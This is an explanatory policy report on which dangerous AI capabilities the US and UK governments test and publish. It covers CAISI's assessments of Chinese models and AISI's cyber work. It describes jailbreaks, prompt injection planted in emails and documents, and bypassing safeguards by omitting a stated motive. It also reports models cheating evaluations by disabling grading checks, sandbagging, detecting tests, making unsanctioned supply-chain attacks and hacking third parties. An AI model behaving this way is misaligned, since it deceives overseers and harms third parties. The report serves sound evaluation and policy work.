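# How national risk priorities shape which dangerous AI capabilities governments test

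## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who runs them for governments?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or growing a pathogen. AI companies run these tests on their own models. Since late 2023, several governments have run them too, mostly through small technical bodies that have no power to regulate. The same governments publish lists of the AI risks that worry them. Whether these lists determine which capabilities they test depends on factors the lists leave out, including what each kind of test costs, who can get access to a model, and who has to agree before a result is published.

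Companies and governments already rely partly on the results of these evaluations to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts.

### A harmless example

TerminalBench is a public collection of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands at a computer's text prompt. A task might, for example, ask the model to repair a broken program in a folder. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave 86 TerminalBench tasks to six models at AISI, the UK AI Security Institute (until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute). Each model had one tool for running system commands, another for running Python code, and a compute budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a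 model reads and writes) per attempt. Small programs called unit tests marked each submission right or wrong. In one version of the experiment, the model was told the result after every submission and could try again while its budget lasted. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement and had to judge for itself whether it had finished. The researchers ran five separate attempts at each task because models do not act identically every time.

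Suppose a model attempts each of 86 tasks five times and succeeds in a hypothetical 258 of the 430 attempts. Its average success rate is 60%. Evaluators often report pass@k instead, which is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in k attempts. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, by AISI researchers, describes pass rates of this sort as the main statistic in the institute's pre-release testing. A model that solves a given task one time in five has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, so the same behaviour can be reported as 20% or 67%. The higher figure is more useful when evaluators are worried about an attacker who can keep trying until something works, and the average is more useful when they want to know how reliable the model is.

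Neither figure means much without a comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union (the Network, for short), recommends measuring human performance on the same tasks to show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. AISI builds this comparison into its cyber tests by defining difficulty levels according to the skill and experience a human would need. In the invented case, professional programmers might complete 75% of the tasks in a working day. An evaluator could then decide in advance that any model reaching 75% goes on to a longer and more expensive round of testing. For a dangerous capability, reaching the threshold would have more serious consequences, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Setting such limits remains difficult, and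 Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

### Elicitation and compute budgets

A model's score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get a good performance out of it. This effort, called elicitation, includes rewording the instructions, adjusting how long the model reasons and supplying better tools. An evaluator who leaves a model on its default settings may miss some of its abilities, while one who tunes the instructions on the same questions used for the final score will inflate that score. As a starting point, the Network suggests that evaluators explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80% of the rest, and keep 20–30% unseen until the final run. Evaluators should also record whether the developer's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer a question about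 nerve agents may still be able to answer it.

Compute budgets have become the most troublesome part of elicitation. Evaluators cap the steps, tokens, time or money that a model may use, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. The caps did little harm until late 2025 because, as AISI explains, most models got stuck early and a larger budget only added cost. Newer models keep making progress as the budget grows. Raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the longest cyber task, in hours of human work, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that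 estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. On a set of medical questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model can check a program by running it but has no comparable way to check medical advice.

If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. Two institutes testing the same model for the same danger can therefore publish different scores, and the poorer institute will tend to publish the lower one. The right budget also depends on which actors a government is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, while results at low budgets are informative about misuse by people with little money.

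### Five kinds of test

The cheapest test is a question set. The model picks from several answers or writes its own, and a program, often another AI model, grades the result. Question sets are good at measuring knowledge. In one, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, according to Bengio and colleagues. That score doesn't show whether a novice with the model's advice could obtain the materials and carry out the work. Question sets also become less useful over time, because models may have seen the questions in training, and once most models score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

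Agent tasks, such as the broken program, measure whether a model can carry out a job from start to finish. They are closer to real use than questions are, but they cost more and can go wrong in more ways. A pass rate doesn't show how a model completed a task, and two models with similar scores may differ in how much disruption they cause along the way. Models have also passed by cheating, for example by looking up answers online or disabling the checks meant to grade them. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators now have to read transcripts as well as count successes.

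Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with a model's help than with ordinary resources. An uplift trial gives one group a model and another group only, say, an internet connection, and compares how they do. If 30% of the assisted novices completed a laboratory procedure and 20% of the others did, the uplift would be ten percentage points. For weapons, these trials provide the most direct evidence available, since the fear is mostly about what people will do with a model, but they are also the hardest to run. A realistic trial of weapons work could breach the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention, so researchers substitute harmless procedures such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues describe the results up to late 2025 as mixed: one recent study found substantial help on proxy tasks, and earlier ones found little or none, with small samples and possibly unrepresentative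 participants. Newer models are usually in use by the time a trial's results are published, and a null result is weak evidence about them. Persuasion is easier to test on people, and AISI ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

In safeguard tests, evaluators act as attackers and try to get past the protections a developer has placed around a model. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such jailbreaks are prompts that defeat the protections across many different requests. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers with limited time or access often miss flaws, so a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the protections are sound. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, users can remove many of the safeguards.

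A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as acting outside its instructions, rather than what it can do. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This finding is about behaviour rather than ability, but both matter for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. The main weakness of propensity tests is that models can often detect that they are being tested. The Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so good behaviour in a test is only modest evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability.

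Official guidance on method is most developed for automated tests, which are the simplest kind. The Network's guide covers these but not agent tasks, safeguard tests, propensity tests or uplift trials. NIST, the US standards agency, also began with automated tests in its draft guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that these tests cannot meet every purpose.

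### Lists of risks

A risk taxonomy is a list of AI risks sorted into categories. Governments and institutes write their own, so one that belongs to no single government is useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its writers had full discretion over the content. The report still has government ties, since the Crown owns the text and AISI staff form part of the secretariat. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States.

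Bengio and colleagues sort eight risks into three groups. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include reliability challenges and loss of control. Systemic risks are labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy. "Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread AI use on society, whereas in the EU AI Act it refers to large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The evidence behind the list stops before December 2025, which is old for this field.

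Not every risk can be tested directly. Evaluating a single model cannot show how AI affects employment, and "loss of control" is too broad to test until someone breaks it into specific things a model might do. To compare governments, this report uses the eleven narrower categories below, which cover the capabilities, tendencies and failures that recur in national risk lists and official tests.

| Capability | What a test looks for | Heading in Bengio and colleagues |
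|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking networks | Cyberattacks |
| Biological | Help with making or spreading pathogens and toxins | Biological and chemical risks |
| Chemical | Help with making or using toxic chemicals | Biological and chemical risks |
| Radiological and nuclear | Help with obtaining or using radioactive or nuclear material | None |
| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | Copying itself to other machines, escaping a closed environment, getting past monitors | Loss of control |
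| Automation of AI research | Doing the work of AI researchers | None |
| Unsanctioned action and deception | Acting outside instructions, misreporting what it did | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | Changing what people believe or do | Influence and manipulation |
| Fraud and other crime | Help with scams, blackmail and abusive imagery | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Foreign influence and hidden backdoors | Slant towards a foreign state, secret triggers that change behaviour | None of its own |
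| Failures in languages other than English | Weaker safeguards or accuracy in other languages | None of its own |

One gap in the right-hand column is automation of AI research, which has no heading among the eight risks, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track it in the safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. Language is relevant to all the other rows, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language that was rare in the model's training data. Chemical and biological risks share a heading, but chemical evaluations have received less attention than biological ones.

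### The testing bodies

Government testing began with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes that month, and Japan followed. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes all three as technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work.

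CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) describes how a statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, called for a network of institutes. Experts from nine countries and the EU were to hold the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US institute, which is part of NIST, became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the newer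 name.

The European Commission's AI Office differs from the network's other members because it enforces binding law on advanced AI, according to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*. The British and American bodies rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later the government had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

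When an institute relies on a developer's goodwill for access to a model, the developer has some say over what the institute can learn. The developer can decide which version to hand over, how early, and whether to switch off the safeguards. But anyone can download and test a model with published weights without permission. For example, AISI has compared the cyber abilities of the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of closed models.

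### From a named risk to a published result

A government's concern about a risk goes through six steps before it leads to a published test result. Someone names the risk in an official document, a ministry or legislature writes a mandate that covers it, and the work receives money and staff. Specialists then build a test, the testing body obtains a model to run it on, and someone decides to publish the result. A priority can stall at any of these steps. Chemistry in the United States is partway through them. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made through a partnership with CAISSI to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. CAISSI still has to obtain models to run it on and decide whether to publish the results.

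Five coverage marks record how far a government has taken a capability:

- **Named**: the capability appears in an official risk list or in a testing body's mandate.
- **Funded for testing**: the government has assigned money or staff to measuring it.
- **Tested**: a public body, or a contractor working for one, has run a test on at least one model.
- **Reported publicly**: the government or its testing body has published a result.
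- **Required**: binding rules oblige developers to test for it themselves.

A capability can receive some marks without the others. A regulator may require developers to run a test that it never runs itself, and an institute may test for years without publishing. The third mark is the hardest to award with confidence because evaluators withhold some biological and chemical results that could help an attacker. If a government is silent, it may have no test, or it may have one it considers too sensitive to discuss.

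A match between a list and a set of tests also doesn't prove that the list came first, because some dangers are easier to measure than others. A program can confirm that a model has broken into a practice server, but no check that simple can confirm that it has manipulated someone. The Network cautions that automating a test favours whatever a machine can score. An institute short of money has good reason to start with those tests, whatever its government fears most.

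## What does the United States test?

The US government has published more about AI models' hacking ability than about any other danger, and the model assessments it released between May and September 2026 all cover Chinese systems. Both patterns match the written instructions of CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. Other testing happens in classified settings or under agreements with companies, so officials probably know much more about American models than they have made public.

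### CAISSI's mandate

CAISSI's mandate refers to AI as SI, short for super intelligence, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports is President Trump's preferred term. Under the mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" allow CAISSI to test for other dangers, but with $10 million a year it has to choose. An official can justify a hacking test by pointing to the mandate, but must first argue that loss of control is a demonstrable risk before testing for it.

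CAISI's duties include looking for the security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that may come with using adversaries' models, including backdoors with hidden triggers. The wording of this duty doesn't cover American models, although a spy or a disgruntled employee could in principle plant a backdoor in one of those too. CAISI is also industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and it represents US interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome. These commercial duties give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

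Until June 2025, the centre was called the AI Safety Institute and had a broader remit. It aimed to advance the science of AI safety, and its concerns included public safety and individual rights as well as national security. The policy behind it was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order singled out models that could help non-experts make CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety to AI security.

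America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, keeps most of the weapons list. It calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with CBRN and explosive weapons, and to check adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It treats human control over AI mainly as a research problem, partly because the armed forces need reliable systems. Nuclear and radiological weapons appear in the plan but not among the examples in CAISI's mandate, most likely because CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and a serious nuclear test would draw on classified information.

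Loss of control is now easier to count as a "demonstrable" risk than it was in 2025. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. After such incidents, CAISI could classify unsanctioned action as a demonstrable cybersecurity risk without any change to its mandate. It has taken a step in that direction with a document, included in NIST's list of the centre's releases, on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. The document gives guidance on handling incidents, but a test would have to measure how readily a model causes them.

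### Published tests of Chinese models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI can test those models without the developers' cooperation. It can also publish its findings without upsetting an American company.

The series began in September 2025 with an evaluation that compared several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on capability, security and political content. The testers found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, a measurement that corresponds directly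 to the duty on foreign influence.

In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that its capabilities trailed the frontier by about eight months (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). The estimate combines benchmarks from five domains using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A 400-point advantage on the resulting scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance. The method allows comparisons between models that took partly different tests. But it reduces performance in all five domains to one number, so a model that is eight months behind overall could be much closer in the one skill that matters to an attacker.

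CAISI, as the centre was then called, published a longer report in July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, and the testers finished on 8 July. They ran the model on their own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that their set-up wasn't reducing its performance. Two of the benchmarks measured offensive cyber skill.

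ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch for the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running code of its choosing. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. The testers also used PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language.

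| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, milestones reached | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive, problems solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench, hidden checks passed | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 came last on all three tests. Its cyber ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, then six months old. Among the American models, Mythos Preview was far ahead at building exploits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag problems, but the margin was too small to settle which was better.

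CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent would read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the American closed models.

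The safeguard results were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused when they gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose. Someone who wants to attack a network can therefore get help by leaving out the motive. These results are a lower bound on the ease of misuse, according to the report, because users of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

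The report's only biology test is of safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although less often than other Chinese models. The graders scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right. A model could therefore score as badly for confidently explaining a procedure that would fail as for explaining one that would work. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weak refusals in biology, but it shows almost nothing about how much the model would help someone make a pathogen.

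The GLM-5.2 assessment omits several of the centre's priorities. It does not test for chemical weapons knowledge, backdoors or foreign influence, though the mandate singles out the last two for adversaries' systems. Backdoors are hard to find, because the trigger could be almost any phrase and a tester who never types it will see nothing unusual. The lack of a test for political slant is harder to explain, because the centre had run one on DeepSeek's models less than a year earlier.

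Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, and the centre published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that the centre rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but the finding is consistent with what the government's testers saw in GLM-5.2. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, also covered only hacking.

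### Testing American models

The report on GLM-5.2 indirectly shows that CAISI also tests American models. For the capability comparisons, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the developers must have helped the testers.

Five American developers have voluntarily agreed to give the government access to their models. The earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Under such agreements, a company can learn of a serious weakness in its model and fix it before release without the public finding out. This makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether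 CAISI tested a particular model, or what happened if it found a problem.

For subjects outside its own expertise, NIST relies on other agencies. In November 2024 it set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's subjects included nuclear and radiological security, biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities, a wider range than the examples in CAISI's present mandate. But the mandate does require CAISI to develop evaluation methods and run tests with the same three departments and the intelligence agencies.

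Testing AI models for nuclear risks is mainly the job of the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and employs the experts who can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. In August 2025, Anthropic described working with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration to assess nuclear risks from Anthropic's models. They had also built a classifier that separates harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones, and it was 96% accurate in early tests. That figure doesn't measure how much the models themselves know about building a weapon, a result that officials have good reason to keep secret.

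The government once published full evaluations of new American models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports that covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The tests therefore included automation of AI research, which CAISI's current mandate does not mention.

### Has CAISSI stopped publishing?

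On 8 November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. According to the report, Congress started asking in August why the centre no longer released its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. NIST's own releases are hard to reconcile with a complete halt. NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and its Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, with an update on 12 August. It published the GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September, after Congress had started asking questions.

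NIST's list shows no further model assessment by early December. That gap of about eleven weeks is roughly as long as the one between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and is too short to prove a change of policy. The centre has also continued to issue guidance. The charge of silence fits American models better, because the last full evaluation of a new American model on the list predates the centre's change of name in June 2025. But if the critics mean American models, the silence began long before August.

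The same news report raised a more serious question about independence. Two former officials said anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also lacked a permanent leader for months. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Other observers think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Outsiders would find it hard to detect White House influence on what CAISI publishes, because the agreements with developers already keep most results on American models private.

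### Draft guidance on uplift

On 24 November, NIST released SP 2400-801, a draft on how to measure uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The agency's earlier draft guidance on evaluation covered automated benchmarks, so NIST is now moving towards the harder tests that involve people.

The published biology results don't measure uplift. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the testers could count how often the model answered a dangerous question. Uplift trials with novices would take much longer, and CAISI would struggle to pay for many. Common methods could still help by making trials at companies and universities easier to compare. The draft guidance doesn't oblige any developer to run a trial.

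Chemistry is at a similar stage. The centre can use the DualChem benchmark for testing, but the two weapons categories have only a benchmark and a draft method between them, and neither has a published capability result.

### Executive Order 14409

The government's most ambitious testing scheme covers only hacking. It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. NIST has a consulting role, and the order doesn't name NIST's testing centre.

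The agencies must first develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They then decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. That phrase could refer to the choice of threshold, to the decision that a particular model has crossed it, or to both.

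A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together, so that defenders can start repairing their systems early. The order sets no separate waiting period before public release.

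All of this is voluntary. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and it gives no agency the power to stop a release if the results are alarming. Under the coverage marks, hacking is named and tested, but federal law does not require developers to test for it. The government has sometimes been more forceful outside the scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer that expects the same treatment may doubt that the framework is really voluntary.

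The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to complete both the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. They completed the framework in August, but that doesn't show whether they met the deadline or whether the benchmark and the threshold were also ready. The order didn't define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations would do the technical work.

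The threshold also depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens would not qualify. Better funding wouldn't close this gap. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements, but the 30-day window would not apply.

### The argument over a secret standard

If the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, the NSA will keep the results, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether the threshold is too high or whether officials have lowered it for a company out of favour. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that is good at finding flaws is useful for both. Taylor, who established the US testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues that powerful systems need consistent checks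 against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". A public standard would let independent researchers repeat the tests and point out mistakes.

There are three arguments for keeping cyber tests secret. A realistic test may contain software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. It may also draw on intelligence about what foreign hackers can already do. Finally, developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident. The GLM-5.2 report gives some evidence for this last concern. Z.ai reported that its model scored between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have seen.

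These reasons are much stronger for hiding the test questions than for hiding the standard. The NSA could describe the level of skill that makes a model "covered", and list the models that reach it, without revealing any exploits. Publishing this information would have drawbacks, since a developer might hold a model just below a known threshold to avoid attention, and a list of the most capable hacking models would interest thieves. But secrecy also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also points out that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find them.

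### Loss of control in state law

State legislatures have gone further than the federal government on loss of control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model can contribute by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

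The largest developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks, and must summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law also requires developers to tell the state when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, did not list evasion of control as a harm in itself. It covered mass casualties or damage caused by CBRN weapons, or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A model that escaped its developer's servers would have been covered only once it caused great harm through such conduct. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend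 it to follow California's approach more closely. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315.

A capability-by-capability comparison of CAISI's mandate, its most detailed report of 2026 and California's law shows most clearly how federal and state priorities differ.

| Capability | CAISSI's mandate | GLM-5.2 assessment | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named | Capability and safeguards | Named, for attacks without meaningful oversight |
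| Biological | Named | Safeguards only | Named, as weapons |
| Chemical | Named | No test | Named, as weapons |
| Radiological and nuclear | Not named | No test | Named, as weapons |
| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | Not named | No test | Named, as evading control |
| Automation of AI research | Not named | No test | Not named |
| Unsanctioned action and deception | Adversaries' systems only | No test | Named in part, as unsupervised crime and deception of the developer |
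| Manipulation | Not named | No test | Not named |
| Fraud and other crime | Not named | No test | Extortion and theft without meaningful oversight |
| Foreign influence and hidden backdoors | Named, for adversaries' systems | No test | Not named |
| Failures in languages other than English | Not named | No test | Not named |

SB 53 comes close to requiring tests for loss of control, but it lets developers design them. Two companies could test for the same danger with very different levels of difficulty, and both could comply as long as they followed their published frameworks. The GLM-5.2 report contains no federal benchmark for evasion of control that California regulators could use to judge whether those tests were hard enough.

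## What does the United Kingdom test?

AISI publishes results on a wider range of dangers than its American counterpart. Besides hacking, its recent work covers persuasion, fraud, escape from closed environments and attacks that models carry out without instructions. The institute's research agenda, published in May 2025, is a better guide to what it tests than the February 2025 announcement of its present name, which mentions only some of these dangers. British law doesn't oblige any developer to run such tests or give AISI a model, so the results also depend on the goodwill of American companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of the White House.

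### The mandate before and after February 2025

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from DSIT, the government department that houses AISI, sets out the institute's first mandate. It lists four subjects for early tests. One was "dual-use capabilities", such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation. Another was societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy. The other two were developers' safeguards, which evaluators would attack, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or replicating autonomously. The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

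On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would study. It also introduced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

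Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and warned that some risks might come from the models themselves rather than from people misusing them. The announcement had left out both points, so someone who had read only the announcement could have concluded that loss of control was no longer a priority.

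Critics saw the change as a retreat. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle said that the AI Security Institute's work would not change. The critics were right about bias, which the institute dropped even though its first mandate had named it, but most of the rest of that mandate survived.

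The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, sets out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The first three match the examples in Kyle's announcement. Autonomous systems and human influence continue work from the 2023 mandate. Societal resilience was new in 2025 and covers matters that few people would call security, such as overreliance on AI and disruption of the labour market. No heading mentions nuclear or radiological weapons, although dual-use science could include them.

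### Hacking

By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber tests. They measure skills such as finding software flaws, gathering intelligence on a target and writing malware, and the hardest are roughly at the level of a human expert. Automated tests can underestimate how much a model would help a skilled attacker, so AISI also uses "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and AI work with the model directly to find out how little human help it needs to complete a task.

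Models' scores on cyber tasks have risen quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

A model can be good at separate tasks and still fail to carry out a whole attack. To test whether models can do so, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long sequence of steps. In early 2026 it reported on tests of seven models on two of these ranges. That spring it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on capture-the-flag problems and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish, according to the institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*.

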